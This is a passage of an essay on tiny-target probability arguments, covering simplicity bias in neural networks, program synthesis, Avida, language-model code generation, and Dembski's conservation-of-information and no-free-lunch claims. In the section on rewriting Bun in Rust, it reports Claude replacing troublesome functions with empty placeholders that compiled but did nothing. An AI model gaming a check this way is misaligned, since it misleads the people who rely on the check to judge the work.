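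A bias towards simple functions helps only if the right function is simple, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that many explanations don't show that it is. Classical theory includes a proof that an inflexible set of functions gives reliable results, whatever the world is like. The newer explanations are based instead on a preference for simple individual functions, which sounds sensible because Occam's razor is familiar. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual functions.

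Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe a model. The formula sin(ax) has only one parameter, a. Yet for some sets of points, of any size we like, we can make its sign match any pattern of yes-or-no labels by choosing the right value of a. It is one of the simplest models by parameter count, but it is flexible enough to memorise.

The theorem in *Deep lifts*, which appeared two months later, supplies part of what was missing by tying generalisation to the existence of a small network that explains the data. But it assumes that such a network exists. Real data may so often allow a small explanation because of how the world is, or because of how people collect and organise data. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider both possibilities, along with the more modest one that each field needs its own answer. Damien Teney's group provides some evidence for the modest version. They trace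 the bias to the standard type of neuron and find it close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to data in tables, where the right answer can change abruptly.

### Ten to the power of 270 conversations

A tiny-target argument appeared again in 2024, when the success of neural networks was already obvious, in a claim about what they could never do. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij and colleagues wrote that they had proved that "achieving human-like intelligence using learning from data is intractable". They estimated that a 15-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations, which is roughly the number of ways to make one yes-or-no choice per second for that long.

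The formal part of the argument concerns computing time. Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can sample human behaviour and wants to find a program that imitates it at least slightly better than chance. They prove that no method can do this in a reasonable time for every possible source of samples, unless some problems that most computer scientists consider intractable are tractable. Applying this result to people requires assuming that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst sources the proof allows.

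In the blog essay *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges treats the claim as a version of the creationist argument about proteins. Gyges replies that almost all of the 10^270 possibilities are nonsense that no algorithm is likely to produce, and that behaviours resemble one another, so a learner can use what works in one case in many others. By the same reasoning, Gyges adds, a phone's autocorrect could not beat chance, which it plainly does. The essay also compares the claim to the no-free-lunch theorems, which average over all possible problems.

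The point about resemblance is the stronger of the two. Even if only one situation in 10^200 made sense, 10^70 would remain, far too many to include in any training set. So besides excluding nonsense, a learner has to handle new situations by their similarity to familiar ones. Chatbots do this whenever they answer a question that nobody has asked before.

The theorem doesn't depend on the number of situations, so calling the whole thing a counting argument is a little unfair. It is closer to the proof that protein folding is NP-hard, which applies to arbitrary chains and implies little about the ones in living things. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy made this kind of objection in a 2024 reply, arguing that the proof rests on an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviours are distributed. Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing it: defining "human-like" precisely enough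 to show that the behaviour itself is hard to learn, and accounting for the inductive biases of the particular learning system.

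## Program synthesis: finding working code among all possible code

Gradient descent works because a small change to a network's parameters usually changes its behaviour only slightly. Ordinary code seems much more fragile, since one missing bracket can stop a program from running. The tiny-target argument therefore seems like it should hold for program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to do a given job.

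Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, a mathematician at the University of Paris, argued this way at the Wistar meeting in 1966. He treated genes as text, and mutations as errors by a typist who doesn't know the language. In the proceedings that Moorhead and Kaplan edited, he said that after random changes to a computer program there is "no chance (i.e. less than 1/10^1000)" of even seeing what it would compute, because "it just jams". He thought it made no difference whether the changes affected single letters or whole blocks.

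Schützenberger gave no measurement or derivation for this figure, and in the discussion he spoke of 10^100 instead. Neither number can be right for a single change. A program of 10,000 characters in an alphabet of 100 has 990,000 possible one-letter changes. If even one of them leaves the program running, the fraction is at least one in a million. A change inside a comment (text that the computer ignores) always leaves it running. Odds like 1 in 10^1000 make sense only for a great many changes made without discarding the failures along the way.

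The geneticist Richard Lewontin told Schützenberger that a large share of single changes leave a protein working. Schützenberger accepted this but asked what principle made it possible and how he could build programs with the same property. Waddington, who was chairing, said, "We are not interested in your computers!" But Schützenberger had a serious point that didn't depend on his number, which was that a search by small changes needs "some built-in matching" between a program's text and what it does. Other researchers later measured how much of this matching exists.

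### Software survives many small changes

In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues made random changes to 22 programs, including common tools for compressing files and searching text. Each change copied, deleted or swapped statements in the source code or instructions in the compiled version. On average, 36.8% of the changed programs still passed all their tests, and the lowest figure for any of the 22 was 21.2%.

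Weak tests could produce the same result, so the researchers changed only code that the tests ran. They also included four small sorting programs whose tests covered every instruction, and about 27% of the changes to these were harmless. They inspected 35 surviving versions of one program, a bubble sort, and all 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, and ten had changed internal values that didn't affect the result.

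Schützenberger's claim was about programs that jam, and one of the experiments tested almost exactly that. Schulte and colleagues checked only whether changed versions of a bubble sort compiled and ran without crashing, and 84.8% did.

Harmless changes can also accumulate. Starting from a sorting program of about 175 instructions, the researchers made one change at a time and threw away every version that failed, until they had 100 working programs, each 250 changes from the original. About a quarter of single changes to this program were harmless. If the effects were independent, making 250 changes at once would have had about a 1 in 10^146 chance of leaving it working. Making them one at a time took about four attempts per change.

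The survivors didn't all behave identically. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and produced 5,000 surviving variants of each program, without testing for the bugs. Between them, some of the variants fixed 12 of the 55 bugs, usually by changing code elsewhere in the program.

These changes only rearranged or removed code that programmers had already written, so unlike typing errors, they could never produce a misspelt command. Random letters would surely do more damage. The average share of harmless changes also varied with the programming language, from 18.6% for OCaml to 39.5% for C++ in compiled versions of the same few sorting methods.

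### How common solutions are among random programs

How well a search from scratch works depends on how many random programs solve the task. Genetic programming, for example, starts with a population of random programs, scores them on a task, and breeds new ones from the best by mutation and by swapping parts. Langdon and Poli (1998), in *Boolean Functions Fitness Spaces*, measured the density of solutions among very simple programs that combined inputs of 0 or 1 using the logical operations AND, OR, NAND and NOR.

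There are 256 possible Boolean functions of three inputs. Langdon and Poli checked every program up to a certain length and ten million random ones at each greater length they tried. A program needs some minimum length to compute a given function. Beyond that length, the number of programs keeps growing exponentially, but the number that compute the function soon grows at about the same rate, so their share stays roughly constant.

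That fraction varies enormously between functions. With six inputs there are 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, functions. Two of these are constant (always 0 or always 1), and together they accounted for 18.6% of random programs. Langdon (2003), in *How many Good Programs are there?*, modelled this more generally and found that most random programs compute constants and the rest mostly compute simple functions. Neural networks with random parameters have the same kind of bias.

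The bias does not help with parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s among the inputs is even. A six-input parity program has to get all 64 possible cases right. In samples of ten million programs at each length, none got more than 37 right, and about 90% got exactly half right. So solutions are very rare, and there are hardly any partial successes for a search to build on.

Adding one operation, XOR, to the language changes this. XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Without XOR, there are 864 programs with two operations and three inputs, and none of them detects an odd number of 1s. With XOR, there are 1,350, and 12 of them work, or about 1 in 112. Solutions to the six-input problem also began to appear in Langdon and Poli's samples once they added XOR. The density of working programs therefore depends on the language, much as the answer to Bertrand's problem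 depends on how one draws the chord.

Stimpson (2011), in *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, compared the time that evolution takes with the density of solutions, D, which is the fraction of programs that work. In two systems, the number of generations needed grew roughly as 1/√D. Making solutions a million times rarer would then make the search about a thousand times longer, while blind sampling would take about a million times longer. But if density falls exponentially with the size of the task, the search time still grows exponentially. When the task split into n independent parts, the number of generations grew only as n ln n. The weasel search showed the same contrast between problems that divide into parts and problems that don't.

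### Digital organisms that needed stepping stones

The best-known experiment on partial rewards used Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for computing time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started each population with 3,600 identical programs that could only copy themselves. Each program had 50 instructions, drawn from 26 possible ones, so there are about 5.6 × 10^70 programs of that length.

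The target was a function called EQU, which compares two strings of 32 bits and marks every position where they agree. A program earned the reward only if all 32 bits of its answer were right. The shortest solution the researchers could write by hand took 19 instructions.

In one set of 50 populations, programs earned extra computing time for performing EQU and for eight simpler logic functions. The reward doubled computing speed for the easiest functions and multiplied it by 32 for EQU. EQU evolved in 23 of these populations. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and it never evolved, even though these populations tried more programs on average (21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million in the first set).

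No particular simpler function was essential for evolving EQU. Lenski and colleagues removed the rewards for one or two simpler functions at a time, in 36 different combinations, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. In the population they studied most closely, EQU first appeared after 111 steps, of which 45 were helpful, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The step just before EQU cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU stopped working, so the harmful change had been necessary.

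Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly such intermediates. As with the weasel program, the experiment doesn't show how often they occur in nature.

Avida's designers had also built in some of the matching that Schützenberger asked for. In many languages, a jump instruction gives a numbered position in the program, so inserting one line earlier can send every later jump to the wrong place. An Avida program instead jumps to a matching pattern of instructions, which still works if the pattern moves. Such features may sometimes arise without a designer. *Emergence of Algorithmic Languages in Genetic Systems* (1997) describes a simulation in which mutation and recombination favoured encodings that made later random changes more likely to produce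 something meaningful.

### Shrinking the space on purpose

Engineers who want a particular program can remove most of the possibilities before the search begins. One way is to use a small language made for the task. For example, a language for tidying up text in spreadsheets doesn't need instructions that draw pictures or open network connections.

Types rule out combinations of operations that make no sense. A type marks a value as, say, a number, a date, a list or a piece of text. Imagine a language with 20 operations, five that accept each of these four types, and programs that apply six operations in a row. There are 20^6, or 64 million, sequences. But if the input is text, only five operations can come first, and only five can follow each operation, because only five accept the type of value it produces. That leaves 5^6, or 15,625, sequences to try.

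Examples can narrow the search further, as in FlashFill, a feature that Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, based on work by the computer scientist Sumit Gulwani. Suppose a user types "A. Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace". There are 1,024 ways to cut the 11 characters of the result into pieces, and several ways to produce many of the pieces. Like the letter-locking monkey, FlashFill solves the parts separately rather than trying every combination. It works out how to produce each of the 66 possible pieces, either by copying part of the input or by inserting fixed text, and then joins pieces that fit end to end.

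Many programs fit a single example, including one that writes "A. Lovelace" next to every name. FlashFill ranks the candidates by rules that favour simple, general programs, an inductive bias its designers chose. If the user adds that "Grace Hopper" should become "G. Hopper", the fixed-text program no longer fits.

A computer can also find informative examples. In counterexample-guided synthesis, which Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced in 2006, one part of the system proposes a program that fits the examples so far. A checker then looks for an input on which that program fails and adds it to the examples. Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers and the first example is 5 and 3. The program "return the first number" fits. The checker then finds 2 and 7, which rules out every program that gets this case wrong, whereas a failed blind guess would rule out only the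 program that was guessed.

These methods can find only programs that the chosen language can express. FlashFill's language can't express a web browser, and a language that could would contain far too many programs for these methods to search.

### A language model as a measure over programs

A language model can write almost any program in ordinary programming languages, but it gives some programs vastly more probability than others. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or symbol. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on patterns in its training text, which includes a great deal of human-written code. The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model is a measure over programs, learned from examples.

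Take a program of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000^200, or about 10^940, strings of that length. If only one of them will do, blind sampling finds it with a probability p of about 10^−940. Suppose a model writes it correctly 5% of the time, so q = 0.05. The active information is

log2(q/p) ≈ 3,118 bits,

or nearly 16 bits per token. To reach 5% on one exact program, the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 98.5% on average. At 90% per token, the whole program would come out right less than once in a billion attempts.

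Many different programs do the same job. If the program has ten variables and each could have any of 1,000 names, there are about 10^30 versions. This raises p to about 10^−910 and lowers the active information by about 100 bits. The remaining 3,000-plus bits must come from what the model learned in training and from the request it receives.

If samples are independent, the chance that at least one of k samples is right is 1 − (1 − q)^k:

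| Chance per sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10^−940 (blind) | 10^−939 | 10^−938 | 10^−937 |

Repeated sampling is therefore powerful only when a model has at least a modest chance of solving the problem. An average success rate can hide whether it does. If a model solves half of a set of problems 10% of the time and the other half never, its average is 5%, the same as if it solved every problem 5% of the time. But with 100 samples per problem, it will solve only half of the set, and more samples won't help.

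### Picking out the programs that work

A correct program among 100 samples is of little use unless someone can tell which one it is. Programmers usually run tests, but a wrong program may pass them. Suppose a fraction r of wrong programs pass and every correct one does. The share of passing programs that are correct is then

q / (q + (1 − q)r).

With q = 5% and r = 1%, about 84% of the programs that pass are correct. On a harder problem where q is only 0.01%, only about 1% of the programs that pass the same tests are correct, so the tests need to be stricter when correct programs are rarer.

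Tests and error messages can also guide the next attempt. If a program of a thousand parts fails because of one faulty part, and the error message identifies it, the model can rewrite that part and keep the rest. The model therefore doesn't have to get everything right in a single sample.

### Rewriting half a million lines

Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. (Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it.) Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong.

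The first full draft didn't work. Rust's compiler, which checks types and how a program uses memory, reported about 16,000 errors, and Claude worked through them file by file. The code then had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks. In the two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and eventually every test passed on six kinds of computer. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. According to Willison (2026), the new version appeared to be running on millions of devices by July 2026.

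Claude wrote about 690 million tokens, including its reviews and discarded attempts, and the final change added about a million lines. At roughly ten tokens a line, it wrote about 70 tokens for every one it kept. The search was so short partly because it started close to its target. The old program already specified what every part should do, and Claude translated it one file at a time.

Most of the failures in this project were failures of checking. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty placeholders that compiled but did nothing. Sumner changed the instructions so that reviewers would reject such workarounds. Other mistakes compiled and looked plausible. In one, the program freed memory that another part was still using, but a reviewing copy of Claude caught the error before the code was added.

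### Proofs that a computer can check

In the language Lean, a mathematical proof is a kind of program, and the type checker accepts it only if every step follows. This check is far stricter than a set of tests, so searching for proofs can succeed even when good ones are extremely rare. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a central conjecture about prime numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Lean version runs to 17.4 million lines.

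At ten tokens a line, there are about 10^800,000,000 possible texts of that length. Even a model that chose 99.99% of the tokens correctly would make about 17,000 mistakes in one pass. But a long proof consists of many smaller results, and Lean can check each one separately, so a mistake in one doesn't invalidate the others.

Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. Both came with Lean versions, as Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The same post reports a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, a combination researchers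 had sought for decades. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song checked and then simplified the argument, but they credit the main ideas entirely to an OpenAI model. Unlike the Bun translation, this was a search for a method that nobody had written before.

Strict checking has made a difference. Aaronson notes that mathematicians have had to retract several AI results that came without Lean proofs, but none that came with one. However, past bugs in Lean's core let people prove that 0 = 1, and Aaronson wants its remaining weaknesses fixed before an AI system learns to exploit them.

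Some targets are still out of reach. No one had proved P ≠ NP by late November, and Aaronson wouldn't guess whether a proof was a day or a year away. But a model's success rate on a problem can change quickly. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes a question in quantum information theory that had been open since 2016. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 made little progress when Yuen tried it on the problem, but about a month later OpenAI had a proof.

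## Whether a helpful bias is itself improbable

Proteins, neural networks and language models all reach tiny targets because something biases them toward those targets. A defender of the tiny-target argument can accept this and ask where the bias came from. Many biases are useless or harmful, like the typewriter with no W. If helpful biases are as rare as the targets they help to reach, getting one by chance is as unlikely as hitting the target by chance. Dembski (2006), in *The Conservation of Information*, asked whether finding a helpful bias, a "search for a search", is any easier than the original search. This argument is better than the original because it doesn't assume that the process is blind.

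### Eight landscapes on three points

Wolpert and Macready (1997) supplied the mathematics in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They consider a finite set of points X and a finite set of possible scores Y. A landscape f gives every point a score, so there are |Y|^|X| landscapes, where the bars mean the number of items in a set. A search checks one point at a time and can use all the scores so far to choose the next point, but it never checks the same point twice. For any two searches a1 and a2, and any sequence d of m scores,

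Σ P(d | f, m, a1) = Σ P(d | f, m, a2),

where both sums run over every possible landscape f. All searches therefore do equally well on average, by any measure of success that depends only on the scores they find. Over all landscapes, climbing uphill finds a peak no faster than going downhill or picking points at random.

If three points, A, B and C, can each score 0 or 1, there are only eight possible landscapes, so we can check them all. One search always visits A, B and C in that order. Another starts at B, goes next to A if it finds a 1 or to C if it finds a 0, and then visits the remaining point.

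| Scores at A, B, C | Fixed search finds | Adaptive search finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The adaptive search produces the same eight sequences as the fixed one, in a different order. Each search finds a 1 within two checks on six of the eight landscapes.

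The general proof works the same way. Among the landscapes that fit the scores found so far, half have a 0 at any given unchecked point and half have a 1, so the choice of the next point makes no difference. After m checks, every sequence of m scores comes from the same number of landscapes, |Y|^(|X| − m), whichever search is used.

The result changes if we leave out some landscapes. Suppose the points are in a row and we keep only the six landscapes where the score changes at most once along the row, which excludes 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1. Checking the two ends finds a 1 on five of the six, while checking A and B finds one on only four. The ends-first search loses this advantage on the two excluded landscapes, where it succeeds once and the other search succeeds twice.

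Not every restriction helps. Suppose exactly one of the three points has a 1. Every search then needs two checks on average, because the 1 is equally likely to be anywhere. Wolpert and Macready note that the theorem still holds for any collection of landscapes that stays the same when we shuffle the scores among the points. They conclude that a search works well only if it matches the problems it faces, and that knowing the problems have some structure isn't enough to choose a search. They also say that the problems people face are certainly not spread evenly over all possible problems.

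### From blind search to Darwin

Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that some features of living things are the work of an intelligent agent. In *The Design Inference* (1998), he proposed a limit on what chance can explain. He multiplied 10^80 particles in the observable universe by 10^45 changes per second and by 10^25 seconds (more than 20 million times the universe's present age) to get 10^150 events. He argued that chance therefore cannot explain an event with a probability below 10^−150 (about 500 bits) if the event also fits an independently given pattern.

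Under equal weighting, any particular chain of 116 amino acids falls below this limit. But that is a calculation about blind sampling, and Darwin's theory includes selection. Dembski's 2002 book, *No Free Lunch*, used Wolpert and Macready's theorem to fill the gap. In a passage quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Intelligent Design explained* (2006), he wrote that no evolutionary algorithm beats blind search when averaged over all the fitness functions of a given class. (A fitness function is a landscape whose scores measure how well organisms survive and reproduce.)

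Häggström (2005), in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, lays out the argument against unguided evolution in two cases. If the real fitness landscape is like one drawn at random from all possible landscapes, natural selection does no better than blind search and fails. If it isn't, a designer must have arranged it to suit natural selection.

Dembski later emphasized the second case more. In replies reproduced in the forum thread *Wolpert's review of NFL* (2002), he wrote that his key point was "displacement", the shifting of complexity from one place to another, and that the theorems were only one example of it. He also said he had never meant to offer a strict mathematical proof.

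### A well-shuffled deck of cards

In his review of the book, also in the thread, David Wolpert complained that it was "written in jello", too imprecise to call right or wrong. He thought there would be a major mystery if Dembski had shown that a search in nature outperformed all but, say, a fraction 10^−50 of the alternatives. But Dembski had never specified the quantities that the theorems require.

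Wolpert also objected that species evolve together, each changing the landscape that the others search, whereas the theorems assume a fixed landscape. This objection is weaker, because the 1997 paper already includes a version of the theorems for landscapes that change over time, and Häggström thought it would be easy to devise one for species that evolve together. According to The Panda's Thumb's *Criticisms of Dembski's No Free Lunch go unnoticed . . . again and again* (2011), Eric Holloway, a supporter of Dembski, took the objection as an admission that the theorem does apply to simple models of evolution.

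Häggström, a mathematical statistician, showed that it doesn't apply even to those if their landscapes are realistic. Drawing a landscape at random from all possible ones is the same as drawing each point's score independently at random, so the scores a search has already found can't help predict the rest. Häggström compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled deck spread face down, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

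On such a landscape, changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as replacing the whole genome with random letters. Häggström remarks that we would all be dead, since everyone is born with new mutations. On real landscapes, similar DNA sequences tend to have similar fitness, and this clustering lets a search by small steps make progress. Häggström adds that clustering doesn't guarantee that evolution will reach the high peaks. Anyone arguing that evolution can't reach them should study realistic landscapes, as Chatterjee and Kaznatcheev did.

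Equal weighting includes clustered landscapes but gives them almost no weight in total, which counts against defending it as the fair choice for someone who knows nothing about the landscape. On a row of 100 points with scores of 0 or 1, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 landscapes, and only 200 of them change score at most once.

Equal weighting also makes it impossible to learn that a landscape is clustered. Häggström imagines testing 1,000 pairs of neighbouring DNA sequences, with each pair far from all the others. The two members of every pair turn out to have almost the same fitness, while fitness varies widely between pairs. A scientist would conclude that neighbours generally have similar fitness. But someone who gave all landscapes equal weight would still have to expect the fitness of untested neighbours to be unrelated.

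This settles the case of a random landscape. If the landscape is clustered instead, Häggström denies that it needs a designer. Similar causes tend to have similar effects throughout nature, and scientists routinely explain why. For example, most single-letter changes to human DNA have no detectable effect on fitness, which biologists explain by noting that most of our DNA doesn't code for anything.

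### The price of a good search

Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks then tried to quantify helpful bias in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009). They treat every advantage over blind sampling as information that someone or something has put into the search. They call this active information and measure it as log2(q/p), where p is the probability that blind sampling succeeds and q is the probability that the assisted search does. On this view, a program that keeps the fitter of two mutated offspring gets its information from whatever determines which one is fitter. They conclude that nobody should describe evolutionary algorithms as creating new information.

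The next step is to suppose that the search itself came from a random draw. Take any collection of searches whose average success probability is p, the same as for blind sampling. Let r be the fraction of them that succeed with probability q or more. These alone contribute at least rq to the average, so rq can't exceed p, and therefore

r ≤ p/q.

Drawing one of the good searches at random is therefore improbable by at least log2(q/p) bits, which is the whole advantage such a search provides. Someone who has to find a good search by luck and then use it is no more likely to reach the target than someone who guesses blindly.

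Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, argue that the true price is usually far higher. Picture a grid of 16 squares, one of which is the target. A search here is a list of 16 probabilities, one for each square, that add up to 1, and it gets a single guess. Dembski and Marks give equal weight to all such lists. With K squares, the fraction of searches that hit the target with probability q or more is then

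(1 − q)^(K − 1).

For 16 squares and q = 1/2, this is one in 32,768. Finding such a search therefore takes 15 bits, while its advantage over blind guessing is only 3 bits. With a million squares, finding a search with a 50% chance of success takes about a million bits, for an advantage of 19 bits.

The paper also remarks that a bias chosen without information will, on average, perform worse than random search. The blog post *On a Remark by Robert J. Marks and William A. Dembski* (2012) calls this surprising, because the usual no-free-lunch result is that searches perform equally well. The results differ because the remark averages active information, measured in bits, rather than the probability of success. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a searcher opens the left one 90% of the time. The searcher still finds the prize half the time, as they would by flipping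 a fair coin to choose a box. But the active information is +0.85 bits when the prize is on the left and −2.32 bits when it is on the right, an average of −0.74 bits.

### Indifference, one level up

The inequality r ≤ p/q is correct, and it supports the useful rule that if a search reliably beats blind sampling, something must bias it towards the target. Dembski and Marks reasonably ask people who write simulations of evolution to state how hard the problem is and how much help the program has. In *No Free Lunch*, a commentary on the 1997 paper, Strauss and Balasubramanian suggest that many papers would never appear if their authors had to explain how they got around the theorem.

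To show that the bias is improbable, however, Dembski and Marks must also assume that nature obtained its search by something like a random draw from their collection. This applies the principle of indifference again, to searches instead of outcomes, and it has the same weakness, because the improbability depends on how we weight the searches. Suppose that each search picks one row of the 16-square grid and guesses a square in that row. One search in four has the right row and succeeds with probability 1/4, so the improbability of drawing one is 2 bits. Under Dembski and Marks's weighting, the improbability of drawing a search at least that good is 6.2 bits. In both collections, the average chance of success is 1/16, the same as for blind guessing.

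Dembski and Marks defend their choice in an abstract posted as *New Dembski-Marks Paper* (Dembski, 2009). They argue that without prior knowledge we must treat all possibilities as equally probable, and they call this principle an underlying foundation of conservation of information. They also prove that the assumption is consistent from one level to the next, because averaging all searches with equal weight gives back blind search. If someone proposes unequal weights, Dembski and Marks count the inequality as information that came from a higher level.

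In one of Dembski and Marks's examples, the target is the bottom right square of a 16-square grid. One search guesses among the four squares of the right-hand column, another guesses among the bottom 12 squares, and a coin decides which to use. The chance of success is 1/6, compared with 1/16 for a guess among all the squares. Dembski and Marks trace this 1.4-bit advantage to the choice of those two searches out of all the possible ones. If that choice also needs an explanation, so does the choice behind it, and so on without end. In a passage quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), they conclude that this regress points to "an ultimate information source qua intelligent designer".

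The answer is consistent as a method of accounting, but it doesn't supply the missing premise. Our ignorance of which search nature uses is not evidence of how nature came to use it. Häggström made this point in the title of his reply to Dembski and Marks, "Uniform distribution is a model assumption", which The Panda's Thumb reported in *Häggström* (2007).

The calculated improbability of a good search need not correspond to anything physical. Suppose a hollow in the ground has an area of one square metre, and the target is its lowest square millimetre. A marble that stuck wherever it landed would have about a one in a million chance of hitting the target. Suppose also that a rolling marble comes to rest there half the time. Dembski and Marks's formula puts the improbability of a search this good at about a million bits, yet gravity, friction and the shape of the ground fully explain the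 marble's success. One can still ask why there is gravity, but the million bits don't measure how hard that question is, since the same law brings marbles to the bottom of every hollow.

The same is true of natural selection. The Panda's Thumb pointed out in 2015 that Dembski and Marks's collection includes searches that don't depend on fitness. Organisms that reproduce at different rates already form a search that favours the fitter ones, so they don't have to find one. Whether that search succeeds depends on the fitness landscape. *Does CSI enable us to detect Design?* (The Panda's Thumb, 2013) therefore interprets the later argument as a claim that a designer had to arrange the landscape so that selection would work, which is no longer an argument that selection is ineffective.

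In *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins*, a 2026 episode of the podcast ID The Future, Dembski still used the principle of information conservation to compare theories of how life began.

Even if the calculated improbability of a helpful bias were right, it wouldn't favour a designer. A designer who chooses good searches more often than chance would also count as a biased search, and so would be improbable by the same reasoning. Dembski and Marks have to exempt intelligence from this reasoning, and nothing in their theorems justifies doing so. It also doesn't help their case that people write the simulations. The physicist Randy Isaac told Marks in *Rejoinder* that a model needs intelligent input because it is a human imitation of a natural process, and that it doesn't follow that the process itself needs any.

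### One bias for many problems

Machine learning has its own no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert published in 1996. Every learning method gets exactly half of the unseen cases right, averaged over all possible ways of sorting cases into two classes. In the three-point example, if A and C both score 1, two of the eight landscapes remain, and B scores 0 in one and 1 in the other, so the known scores don't help predict B. But if the score can change at most once along the row, B must be 1.

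Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real data are far simpler than random data, and that ordinary learners already prefer simple answers. They are disputing many engineers' reading of the theorem, that every kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. That reading would help Dembski and Marks, because someone would have to supply the right bias again for each new problem.

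The first claim uses Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a string's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Fewer than 2^(n − k + 1) programs have n − k bits or fewer, so at most a fraction 2^(1 − k) of n-bit strings can be shortened by at least k bits. The chance of shortening a random string by at least 100 bits is less than one in 10^29.

A trained network can be used to compress labels. Directly writing out the labels for 50,000 images in ten equally common classes takes about 166,000 bits. If a network gives every correct label a probability of 90%, anyone who has the network needs only about 7,600 more bits to recover all the labels. The labels are therefore compressible if the network itself fits into less than about 158,000 bits. Goldblum and colleagues applied this method with compressed versions of real networks and saved space on standard image datasets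 and on most of the tabular datasets they tried. They could therefore reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels were drawn uniformly at random from all possible labelings.

They also proved their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels are random, almost certainly no model with a description much shorter than the labels can do noticeably better than guessing, even on the examples it has seen. This is consistent with the earlier finding that networks can memorise random labels, because those networks had room to store them.

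Goldblum and colleagues tested whether learners share a preference for simplicity by training networks designed for photographs on tables of data, such as airline delays, rearranged into images. The tables have no spatial pattern for such networks to exploit, but the trained networks' compressed size was still small enough to guarantee that much of their success would carry over to new cases. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences that short formulas could generate. This preference was stronger in larger versions, and even language models with random, untrained parameters had some.

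A single preference for simple answers helps with photographs, flight delays and number sequences, so nobody has to find a new bias for each. Dembski and Marks's method would count a separate improbability for each of these targets, as it would for each hollow the marble rolls into. The shared preference doesn't make one learner the best for everything, and Teney's group found the standard bias poorly suited to some tables.

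A defender of the regress can still ask why the world produces compressible data. Goldblum and colleagues measure this regularity but don't explain it, and they link the question to David Hume's problem of how past experience can justify any belief about the future. If all possible worlds deserved equal weight, past sunrises would be no evidence for another one tomorrow. The problem therefore extends beyond evolution, and anyone who learns from experience has already rejected equal weighting. Physics may one day trace the regularity to deeper laws. Calling those laws improbable would require a probability measure over possible laws of nature, and nobody knows of a process that draws laws at random.

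## Where the argument holds: keys, gases and parity functions

Compressible data contain patterns that a learner can use. Cryptographers try to design ciphers with no patterns that an attacker can use, so that the only way to find a key is to guess. When they succeed, the tiny-target argument is sound, because it depends on the usually unstated premise that the search is blind, and here that premise is true.

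### The weaker cipher has more keys

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another letter throughout a message. The key is the list of replacements, so there are 26! keys (26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1), which is about 4 × 10^26, or 2^88. DES, a cipher that the US government adopted as a standard in 1977, has 56-bit keys, so there are 2^56 of them, or about 7 × 10^16. Hobbyists solve substitution ciphers by hand, even though these have more than five billion times as many keys as DES.

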